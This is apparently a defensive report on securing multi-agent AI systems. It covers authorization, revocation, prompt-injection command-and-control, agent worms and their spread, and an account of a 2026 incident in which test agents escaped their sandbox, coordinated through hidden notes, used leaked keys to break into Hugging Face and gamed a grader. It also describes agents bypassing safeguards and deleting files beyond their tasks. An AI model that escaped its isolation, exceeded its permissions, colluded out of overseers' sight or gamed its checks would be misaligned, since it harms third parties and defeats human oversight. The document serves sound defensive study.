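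In the second scenario, an agent saved files to a backup server. Its instructions described downloads as urgent and told it not to accept errors. An attacker asked it to download malware. In the third, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post containing login details from a technical document and falsely claimed that management had approved it. In some runs of every scenario, the agents bypassed the safeguard that had blocked them.

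Irregular does not give the number of runs. It refers to "several runs" of the wiki scenario, describes one successful run of the backup scenario, and says that the agents refused in most runs of the social media scenario. Its report therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs. The experiments are also hard to repeat because the models are unnamed, and the simulated systems had weaknesses that a careful company would have fixed.

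TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* quotes the company's blog statement that "No adversarial prompting was involved". That is true only of the wiki scenario. In the other two, a malicious user made the request but did not tell the agents to evade any control. Even in the wiki scenario, the developers had told the lead agent to get its helpers past obstacles, which a model could reasonably treat as permission.

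Irregular suggests four contributing factors: freedom to run any command, motivational instructions, error messages that contain clues to a workaround, and pairs of agents that encourage each other. These are plausible, but the report includes no comparison runs with calmer instructions or a single agent. A clinic could still reasonably remove "do not take no for an answer" from its agent's instructions, since the phrase does little to help an agent look up delivery dates.

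### How often agents overstep on harmless tasks

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs in all. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish, some project files and the only copy of a set of live passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond the task in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across the products, so the software around the model mattered a great deal. The researchers kept only scenarios with traps that separate careful agents from careless ones, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

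Explicit limits in the prompt also helped. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped 17.1 per cent of the time when the researchers removed that passage. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test designers, who may accidentally give agents the answer. It is also a reason for users to write limits down, although, as in Yue's case, a written limit can drop out of the agent's context.

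It can be difficult to judge whether an agent has overstepped. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty with 30 security-testing tasks that nobody can complete without leaving the permitted scope, so any agent that succeeds has broken its limits. Agents that fail still need to be checked, since they may have left the scope without reaching the goal.

### A formal test and what it misses

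Ge offers a simple test for whether an action is unauthorised. Each agent $A$ has a set of permitted tool calls, $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{auth}}(A)$, and a call $t$ is unauthorised if it lies outside the set:

$$t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{auth}}(A).$$

If the clinic's first agent may only search mail and add calendar entries, a call to delete an entry fails the test. Software can check this without a language model, and no email can change the result as long as the agent cannot edit the list of permitted actions.

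The test cannot detect a confused deputy. Suppose the clinic's accounts agent may read the salary table because the manager needs a monthly report. If the receptionist, who may not see salaries, asks for the table, the agent makes the same call as it does for the manager, so the test gives the same result. A more detailed list of calls wouldn't help, because only the requester differs.

It also misses attacks that use only permitted calls. Ge defines prompt injection as added text that changes the agent's behaviour and produces at least one call outside the permitted set. Under that definition, a stranger who gets the clinic's agent to put patients' details into a permitted courier query has not carried out a prompt injection.

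A better test considers the requester, the purpose and the context as well as the call. A call would be authorised only if all of these hold:

1. The agent may make the call.
2. The requester is entitled to ask for the result.
3. The call serves the purpose of the task.
4. Current circumstances allow it. For example, nobody has withdrawn the approval, and the data may go to that recipient.

The receptionist's request fails the second condition, the courier query fails the third, and a payment to a supplier whose approval the manager cancelled this morning fails the fourth. The second condition concerns what people may ask an agent to do, which can include things they couldn't do themselves. For example, a patient can't edit the clinic's calendar but may ask a booking agent for an appointment.

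Siu and colleagues express much of this formally. They record permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, each linking someone to a resource they may use. A confused deputy occurs when

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R.$$

Their overall definition of a secure action has a flaw. It requires every action to serve the user's objective, and every instruction behind an action to come from a logged-in source unless the action serves that objective. Any action that meets the first requirement is exempt from the second, so the second never rules anything out. In their example, a recipe site tells the shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation, but the definition would allow it because paying serves the shopping task.

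*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) would fix this by letting outside information settle a choice within a permission but not widen the permission. For example, if the user has approved sending a report to a partner's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice. If a document asks the agent to copy in Bob, that would add a new recipient, so the agent needs fresh approval from someone entitled to give it.

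Ge accepts that nobody can list every permitted call for a task described in ordinary language, and uses a second language model to judge whether each call serves the original task. Five such judges blocked between 93 and 98.5 per cent of malicious calls that came from injected text or poisoned documents. The best judge that ran locally caught about 98 per cent, but it also blocked 9.7 per cent of harmless calls in Chinese and 20.1 per cent in English. If 100 of a company's 10,000 daily calls were malicious, it would stop about 98 of them along with at least 960 harmless ones. When another model reviewed the judge's refusals, the share of harmless calls blocked fell to between 1.9 and 6.7 per cent.

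The attackers in that experiment did not adapt to the judge. The judge was also given only the task and the call, so a receptionist's request for salaries followed by a query for them would have looked consistent.

### Permissions that go out of date

A permission that is correct one day can be wrong the next. The Five Eyes agencies' scheduling scenario showed the danger of checking permissions only at start-up. Even a credential that is still valid gives the clinic only part of the information it needs.

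Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each of them one purchase. Both stay within their limit, but the user ends up with two items. The same can happen with one agent if the shop's reply is lost and the agent tries again. Their remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the limit and reserving the purchase happen in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last permitted purchase. Each attempt should also carry the same reference number so that the shop can ignore duplicates. This is harder with agents because a model may change the order or choose a different shop after a failure, and the number then no longer matches.

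Restrictions can also be lost as they pass between systems. For example, a user may approve sending one summary to Alice, and the approval software may record this correctly but then issue a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service will then accept a message to anyone.

When someone withdraws a permission, the right decision depends on how it was granted. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that two systems with identical current permissions can need opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. At the clinic, the ordering agent might have access to the supplier account because the manager alone granted it, or because the manager and the clinic's owner each granted it separately. If the manager withdraws permission, the agent should lose access in the first case and keep it in the second.

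Choi and colleagues also tested whether models could work this out, using 16 pairs of cases that called for opposite answers. Four open-weight models got at most two pairs right when given a short extract of the history. They got 15 or 16 right when trusted software supplied the decision. The software should therefore keep the record of who granted what and make the decision itself.

### Long chains of delegation

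Each time one agent hands work to another, some of the original limits can get lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows one such path:

1. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message from an outsider.
3. The message asks for a payment.
4. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent but not the limit that the task was read-only.
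5. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can identify the caller but has no way of knowing that an outsider's email led to the call.

Every credential in this chain is genuine, but the attack would fail if each agent passed on the limit along with the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent pass on only the authority the subtask needs. An agent with read-only access could then never authorise another agent to pay on its behalf. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that every step should carry cryptographic proof linking it to a person's decision. The proof shows that someone approved the chain, but the software must still check that the payment matches what that person approved.

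### Checking authority at each action

Organisations can remedy stale decisions and lost limits by checking authority at the moment of each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise them to send every request to a central service that decides whether to allow it, and to require fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers commonly use to connect models to tools. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether the values in a call, such as the destination of a payment, were allowed. Developers can add this check themselves.

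Mellafe Zuvic's check, ScopeGate, runs between the model and its tools. It refuses any tool or account that is not on an approved list and any payment above a ceiling. It also requires a reference number to prevent repeats, and refuses the call if an error occurs. The approved lists must never come from a model's output, or an attacker who misleads the model could change them.

All 48 prepared attempts to get past the final version failed. An earlier version had let through a malformed payment amount, which the tests exposed. An AI attacker that saw the reason for each refusal then made 29 unauthorised attempts, which also failed. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

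ScopeGate's published rules don't cover who is making the request. If a receptionist with no authority over payments asks the agent to pay an approved supplier a modest sum, the call passes every check. The clinic would have to add a rule about who may request payments, since a general-purpose product can't supply one.

A system can check every call without asking a person each time. Zhou and Zhang suggest that one approval should cover all the calls needed to carry out a decision, as long as its conditions still hold. The manager could approve an order once and see a second request only if the price or the supplier changed.

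### Stopping work already in progress

Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has handed out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "orphaned instances" for helper agents that keep running after their supervising agent ends. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls in several agent frameworks, notes that A2A can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel everything, and that even a single cancellation may not succeed. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message carry on working.

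Training the model better would not solve this. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that even when a model never resists shutdown, another agent's action can still go ahead if the coordinating software has no barrier against it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's earlier work can still take effect after an operator has received confirmation that the task is cancelled, withdrawn the agent's token and seen the program close. A message the agent sent may be waiting in another company's queue, where a worker can still turn a reservation into a purchase. Shutting down that worker isn't a good solution, because it may also be doing legitimate work for someone else.

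Their method first withdraws the original authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every outside service then blocks actions that depend on the old authority, and the operator accounts for each message in transit. If any service can't confirm its position, the result is "indeterminate" and the operator must not treat the shutdown as complete. In simulated tests without real providers, neither cancelling the task alone nor withdrawing the authority alone stopped a scheduled action, but adding the block did. The method can't reverse an action that finished before the block was in place.

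The clinic should therefore start with the services, first asking the bank to refuse payments from the agent. It should then close the agents and their helpers, cancel the keys, and ask each supplier about orders with no recorded outcome. Zhou and Zhang advise treating such an order as one that may have gone through, because assuming it failed could lead to a second purchase.

### Hijacked or misaligned?

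A security team watching the logs may not be able to tell a hijacked agent from a misaligned one, because both make valid calls that their principals didn't want. The distinction arguably makes no difference at that point, since the same steps for blocking, stopping and cancelling apply. Mellafe Zuvic's payment check, for instance, refuses an unapproved account whether the model is following a malicious email or someone tampered with its training.

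The right repair depends on the cause. After a hijacking, the clinic can remove the attacker's text from the mailbox, memory and shared notes and put the same model back to work. If the agent overstepped without outside influence, removing text won't help, and the same model with the same instructions is likely to do it again. If the model's training was tampered with, the clinic needs to replace the model. A mistaken diagnosis in either direction can leave the cause in place. For example, the clinic might rewrite the agent's instructions while a fraudster's note stays in its memory.

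There is no reliable way to trace an agent's action to the input that caused it. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem and consider current methods coarse. They also warn that a model's own account of which instruction it followed may be a rationalisation, so asking the agent is not enough.

A team can test whether the suspicious email caused the behaviour by rerunning the task many times in an isolated copy, with the email removed. Many reruns are needed because an agent may overstep unprompted, as Claude Code did in 17 per cent of runs in Qu and colleagues' tests without stated limits. At that rate, five reruns in a row would show no overstepping about 39 per cent of the time, and it takes 17 reruns to bring that below 5 per cent.

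Some incidents require both removing a malicious user's access and changing the agents' instructions. In Irregular's social media scenario, a malicious user supplied the goal and the agents worked out for themselves how to get past the block. Closing that user's account would not stop the agents from doing the same for the next person with an urgent request, and the user could still try another agent if the only change were calmer instructions.

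## How compromised agents are steered remotely and infect others

Command and control is a channel through which an attacker keeps sending instructions to compromised systems. Lateral movement is the spread of a compromise from one agent, account or system to others. Either can occur without the other. An attacker may send new instructions to a single hijacked agent every day without the compromise spreading. An instruction that copies itself may reach a hundred agents after the attacker has lost all contact with it.

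### Remote control of an agent

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the clinic agent's memory to forward invoices to an outside address. The agent will keep doing that, and only that, until someone removes the instruction. If the instruction is instead to follow whatever a certain web page says, the attacker can change the agent's task at any time by editing the page.

Brodt and colleagues give two conditions for controlling a compromised agent remotely. The compromise must persist, because an agent that forgets the attacker's page when the session closes will not return to it. The application must also fetch data from the internet that the attacker can change.

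Only two of the 36 attacks and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed achieved such control through prompts alone. In ChatGPT ZombAI, from October 2024, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check discussion threads on GitHub, a code-hosting site, for new commands. In Reprompt, from January 2026, Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server. Strictly, only ZombAI meets both conditions, because Reprompt did not outlast the session. The count could also be higher, because ZombieAgent, which kept ChatGPT reading the attacker's email, looks like a channel for new commands too, though Brodt and colleagues don't count it as one.

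In several other attacks, the prompt led an agent to run a program, and the attackers then took control using ordinary remote-control malware. Conventional security software has a fair chance of detecting that malware, but less chance of detecting a control channel made up of page visits, because visiting pages is part of the agent's normal work.

A defender can break the channel by deleting the memory entry, blocking the fetch or restricting the action that follows. Deleting the entry works only if staff find it. Blocking the page's address cuts off every agent that uses it, including those that nobody has identified yet. A list of approved sites gives limited protection unless it names particular pages or projects, because ZombAI took its orders from GitHub, which many companies would approve. Where such a list is impractical, software can withdraw an agent's riskier tools, such as outgoing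 mail, once the agent has read an outside page. New orders could still arrive, but the agent couldn't carry out the most harmful ones.

Remote control also makes an attack harder to reconstruct. Investigators can read a fixed instruction in full from an agent's memory, but if the memory holds only a link, the attacker may have emptied the page it leads to. The clinic therefore needs to save copies of the pages its agents read. It should also block the page's address before cleaning the memory, so that no agent can collect another order in the meantime.

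### From one agent to the next

Lateral movement can happen within a single application. Its agents often report to a coordinating agent, and if one of them returns hostile text, the coordinator may act on it by launching another agent with different tools.

A compromise can also spread from one application to another. In a 2025 demonstration on Google Assistant, a calendar invitation let an attacker control smart-home devices and conduct covert surveillance through the video-call program Zoom. The assistant had permission to open other programs on the same device. Applications on different machines can affect each other if one reads what the other stores. In AgentFlayer, another 2025 demonstration, text in a ticket on Jira, a work-tracking tool, reached the coding assistant Cursor and led to the theft of credentials.

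Infections usually spread between users through messages. A compromised email assistant copies the attacker's text into the emails it writes, and the recipients' assistants then read it, so one successful injection can compromise many systems.

Brodt and colleagues found lateral movement in none of the three attacks from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Most of these 11 attacks were not self-spreading. In four of the 11, the agent used broad permissions to reach further than it should have.

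### Worms in the laboratory

A worm is a program that copies itself from one system to the next. Three Israeli researchers demonstrated one called Morris II in 2024. They named it after the Morris worm of 1988, which disabled a tenth of the internet, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. Morris II spreads if an email assistant stores an incoming message, retrieves it while drafting a later one, follows the instructions in it and copies them into the new message.

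The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail became public after its collapse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the results from the updated study. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over 20 successive hand-overs, the copying and data theft kept working almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A loss of about 2 per cent at each hand-over would produce that fall. These tests took place in a controlled set-up, so they are evidence that such a worm can work, not that one had spread.

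*Prompt Infection* (2024) applied the idea to groups of agents that message each other directly. The instructions arrived in a web page, PDF or email, and Brodt and colleagues classify the result as "saturation". The instructions did not persist between sessions, so closing all the agents at once would have ended the outbreak, unless one of them later read the same source again.

Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a research virus for coding agents, built in 2025 during a few weeks when several popular products had serious flaws at the same time. According to daily.dev's *AgentHopper*, a summary of the post, the virus could spread through GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q, AWS Kiro and Amp Code. It travelled in Git repositories, the shared project folders that developers copy to their own computers. The vendors have since patched the flaws, but the case shows that using several brands of agent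 would not have protected a company from a virus written for all of them.

ZombieAgent, the January 2026 attack on ChatGPT's memory, could also copy itself and, unlike Prompt Infection, persist after a session ended. Brodt and colleagues judge that it reached five of their seven stages, the most of any attack on their list.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from tests of OpenClaw on an isolated network. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent saved the attacker's text to its own instruction file, carried out a planted task after a restart and then passed the text on in a new conversation. Of 2,250 attempts on five models, 63 per cent succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax M2.5.

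The success rate also depended on the route. It was 82 per cent when an infected agent recommended a malicious skill, 55 per cent when it sent the instructions in a message and 51 per cent when it shared a link. Messages became less effective as they spread because each agent reworded them, and chains of messages averaged three hand-overs out of a possible five. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 because every agent downloaded the same file. The marketplace could stop the skill route by removing that file, but nobody could delete a message that exists in many wordings.

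Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real use, where people write in the same channels and might notice an agent asking others to change their settings. They also tested none of the leading closed models, which resist injection more often. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) went further in one respect, with a worm that spread between different agent programs through the files they keep, with no person involved.

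In Microsoft Copilot for Word, the spread does depend on people. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy found a way for hidden instructions to pass from one document to another when somebody uses the first as a source. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026 and tried twice to fix it. After 144 days, with the problem still unfixed, Måløy published the finding but not the text of the attack. This kind of attack spreads only as fast as people reuse documents, but financial reports and contract templates can stay in use for years.

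### Worms outside the laboratory

The three entries that Brodt and colleagues class as AI worms are all research demonstrations, but Miasma, the configuration-file worm mentioned earlier, spread in the real world. According to Dr. Web's *Miasma-Wurm*, a German trade report, Microsoft and GitHub disabled 73 repositories after someone used a hijacked account to insert the worm's code. More than 113 infected repositories are on record. Opening an infected project was enough to start the worm, and for Cursor it also used a prompt injection disguised as a set-up step.

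Miasma relied on coding agents to start, then spread by stealing login tokens and writing itself into every repository those tokens could open. Turning off automatic start-up tasks and cancelling the stolen tokens would have stopped it, but a model that resisted every injection would have done little.

*The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes a near miss from the same year. Somebody tampered with the software package for Cline, a coding agent, so that it installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 machines before anyone detected it. Lemmer-Webber accepts that this was not quite a worm, since the installed agents did not infect others.

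Neither incident shows agents infecting one another through planted text that their models obeyed. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a laboratory worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer it meets. The computers it infects need not run any agents, so the main defences are patching and network security.

### A simple model of spread

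Let $k$ be the number of other agents that a compromised agent contacts and $p$ the chance that each one obeys. The average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects is then

$$R = k \times p.$$

With eight contacts and a 20 per cent chance of infecting each, $R$ is 1.6. The number of newly infected agents grows by an average of 60 per cent each round, so the fifth round adds about ten. An outbreak can still die out by chance. The first agent has a 17 per cent chance ($0.8^8$) of infecting none of its contacts, and the overall chance that the outbreak dies out is about 30 per cent.

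At a 10 per cent chance, $R$ is 0.8 and each round is on average smaller than the last. An outbreak that starts with one agent reaches

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

agents on average, including the first. The average hides a wide range. In 43 per cent of cases the first agent infects nobody, so some of the remaining outbreaks must be much larger than five.

In the formula, halving the number of contacts has the same effect as halving the chance of success. A defender can often count and reduce the contacts, but the chance of success depends on an attack that nobody has seen yet.

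This model of spread can mislead a defender because agents in real networks often run on the same AI model and so share a weakness. Qiao and colleagues found, in small tests, that a prompt that worked well on one agent was also likely to work on the others. Suppose a fifth of all agents always obey a certain message and the rest never do. The average chance is still 20 per cent, but if the vulnerable agents all belong to one company and mostly contact one another, each infects nearly all of its contacts. The company loses every agent while the average across all companies looks tolerable.

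Clustered contacts can also slow an outbreak. If an agent is infected by a message from one of its eight contacts, sending the message back infects no one new. That leaves seven contacts to infect, so $R$ falls from 1.6 to 1.4. In a closed group of nine agents, the outbreak can infect at most nine, however high $R$ was at the start.

Repeated exposure, by contrast, makes spread more likely. If each contact receives the message twice and the attempts are independent, a 10 per cent chance of infection becomes 19 per cent and $R$ rises from 0.8 to 1.5, so a shrinking outbreak becomes a growing one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 54 to 78 per cent on DeepSeek V3.2 and from 22 to 40 per cent on Kimi K2.5.

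The model also leaves out cleaning. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread through 40,000 agents, assuming that each contacts five others in every cycle and that a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, between 37 and 58 per cent would remain infected, depending on the model. These percentages are not forecasts, because the number of contacts is assumed and the agents mix at random, but they show why cleaning agents one at a time may fail while the others keep sending the same message.

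### Authenticated messages

Authentication lets an agent check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. A2A uses established web standards for this, including signed tokens. Ge proposes that agents attach to each message a short code calculated from its contents and a secret key. The receiving software repeats the calculation, and a mismatch means someone altered the message or the sender did not have the key.

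This stops impostors, but the clinic's first agent could still pass on a fraudster's bank details. The receiver accepts any message $m$ that arrives with the correct code $H(s, m)$, where $s$ is the secret key and $H$ the calculation. The sender's software holds $s$ and calculates the code for whatever text the model outputs, so the code is correct even when an attacker's text has shaped $m$.

Zhang and colleagues examined the OpenClaw settings that 36 users had publicly backed up, and 29 of the 36 required callers to authenticate. Authentication would not have stopped their worm, because the worm arrives through a channel the agent has already accepted.

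Signatures help more after an attack. They show which agents passed a message on, and cancelling one agent's key cuts that agent off from all the others at once, provided they check for cancelled keys.

### Limits on who may instruct whom

Besides limiting which details each sender may change, the clinic could require a fixed message format, as Ge's design does. If the clinic's ordering agent accepts only an order number and a delivery date, a message has no room for an instruction. Adding a free-text field for comments removes most of this protection, but people tend to want one.

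Short-lived tokens that cover only the current subtask also help, because an infected agent's request for anything else would fail. The version of OpenClaw that Ge examined in March 2026 had no such tokens.

How far an infection spreads depends as much on which agents can message each other as on what the messages contain. If nine agents can all message one another, each has eight contacts. If eight of them can message only the ninth, a coordinator, an infection that starts in one of the eight must pass through the coordinator to reach the others. At a 20 per cent chance of infection per contact, it infects about 1.5 agents on average, including the first. An infection that starts in the coordinator infects 2.6. The coordinator should therefore have the strictest checks and be the last agent allowed to read outside text.

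Brodt and colleagues add a filter that compares what an agent reads with what it writes and flags text that appears in both. The filter is easy to install and suited to detecting worms that copy themselves, but it needs frequent updating and will also flag ordinary forwarding and quotation, which are common in office email.

### Separate domains

A domain here is a group of agents with its own memory, credentials and shared stores, and only a few links to anything outside, all supervised. The clinic could put the agent that reads outside mail in one domain and the ordering agent, which has access to money, in another. An infection in the first domain could spread beyond it only through those links, however high $R$ is inside.

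In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a barrier's effectiveness depended heavily on where it was placed. They compared limits on which commands an agent could run with a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards any changes when the session ends.

| Stage of infection | No added control | Limited commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saves the text to its instruction file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
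| Planted task runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Limiting commands stopped the visible harm, but most agents still saved the text and passed it on. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would think the agents were uninfected. The paper is inconsistent about whether the limit also stops remote control. It describes a version of the planted task that fetches new orders without running a command, which would survive the limit, but the version in these tests ran a command, so the limit blocked it.

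The sandbox result is strong for worms that need to change a stored file, but the sandbox would not stop a message that passes through a whole group of agents within one session, as in Prompt Infection. It also discards changes the owner wanted to keep. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox switched on. Only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, and careful operators may not publish theirs, so the true share of deployments that use the sandbox is uncertain.

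Written warnings worked as unevenly against worms as against single injections. The most specific warnings that Zhang and colleagues found in public use cut the worm's success from 65 to 37 per cent. An article on a different study, *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, reports that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas protected Claude Haiku 4.5 almost completely. None of more than 150 hostile texts, each refined to spread, got past one hand-over. The studies used different models and attacks, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the attacker's text often ended up in the same file as the warning, where the model gave both equal weight. Warnings take almost no effort to add, so they are worth including, but defenders shouldn't count on near-complete protection.

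### Why a team of agents may check less than one

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a team of agents will catch a compromised member just because more of them look at the work. It compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, on two software tasks. No agent was hostile. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met.

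In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from one task.

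The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams tested less than single agents and noticed harm less often. When they did notice it, they were less likely to act, because each agent kept to its own part. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task, and the difference fell to four points after controlling for these three behaviours. For the recommender, the same behaviours explained a consistent part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

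Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did little better. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. All the models were Anthropic's, and the study did not test attacks. Its relevance to infected agents is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because an agent that ignores a fault outside its own part is unlikely to question an odd instruction from another agent.

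The remedies can conflict with the defences against spread. A group chat of nine agents gives each one eight contacts, the arrangement most favourable to a worm. An agent with authority over every part of the system is also the most valuable one to compromise. The clinic could let such an agent read everyone's work and stop payments but not start them, and require a person to approve any change it proposes.

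## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, in which no outsider had taken control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set their goal, and no outsider had planted instructions for them, stolen their keys or posed as their owner. The agents went far beyond the authority OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI began to stop them only six days after the break-in had ended. A threat model built around outside attackers would not have covered this case.

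### The test and the isolation it relied on

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. An OpenAI technical report from August 2026 says the company runs such tests before releasing a model, to learn how capable the model is and which safeguards it needs.

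OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without several protections that its customers' versions have: classifiers that block high-risk hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces while working, but did not run them on these tests, so it relied on isolation to make up for the missing protections.

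Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other. To install software, the agents used an internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog service that fetches software packages from the internet and stores them. Every agent could reach this service, and it could reach the internet, although OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

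*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

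On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the package service to ask whether another agent had the file. A day later, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login to the service.

| Date in 2026 | Boundary that failed | Warning missed |
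|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Between agents that should have worked alone | Notes between agents built up in the package service |
| 13 May | Between the agents and other people's accounts | An agent used a Hugging Face user's key that it had found in public |
| 26 May | Between the research environment and the internet | An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Between ordinary users and administrators of the package service | An alarm sounded, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
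| 4–7 July | None new; the package service broke down under the agents' activity | Responders rebuilt it and OpenAI restarted the tests without grasping what the message board meant |
| 8–9 July | The internet boundary again, and the sandbox itself | A new message board appeared within about a day |
| 10–13 July | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intruder, but OpenAI did not know the intruder was its own |
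| 13–19 July | OpenAI's own research cluster | None; an alarm on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests |

People at OpenAI had seen the message board twice before the break-in. A team noticed it in late May, and the responders to the June alarm linked that alarm to agents passing messages through the package service. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know how significant the board was. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical reading of the technical report, says that on several occasions a team saw the board and decided not to interfere or tell anyone senior. OpenAI does not explain why the team didn't act, but concedes that early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

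An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found another missed sign. OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times in September. Other researchers agreed that this looked like an attempt to find a way in, though none found evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI had disclosed the stolen key, but researchers told Reuters that it had not disclosed the full extent of the probing.

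On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys that users had exposed in public, and posted them on the message board. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had gone from one component to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They reached 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. The agents worked from an application they had taken over, which a customer was running without a login on Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

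Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorting its security alerts connected the signals that exposed the intrusion. When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, the company did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files until 20 July, after the alarm inside its own network. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

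### Why the agents went so far

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR reports that ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30 to 40 per cent. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a model could pass an impossible task without solving it as intended.

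The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without attacking the programs. They did not simply submit these flags, because the published description of ExploitGym says the grader also checks how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents then broke into another company, partly to get around a rule that OpenAI was not enforcing, and doing so could not have raised their scores.

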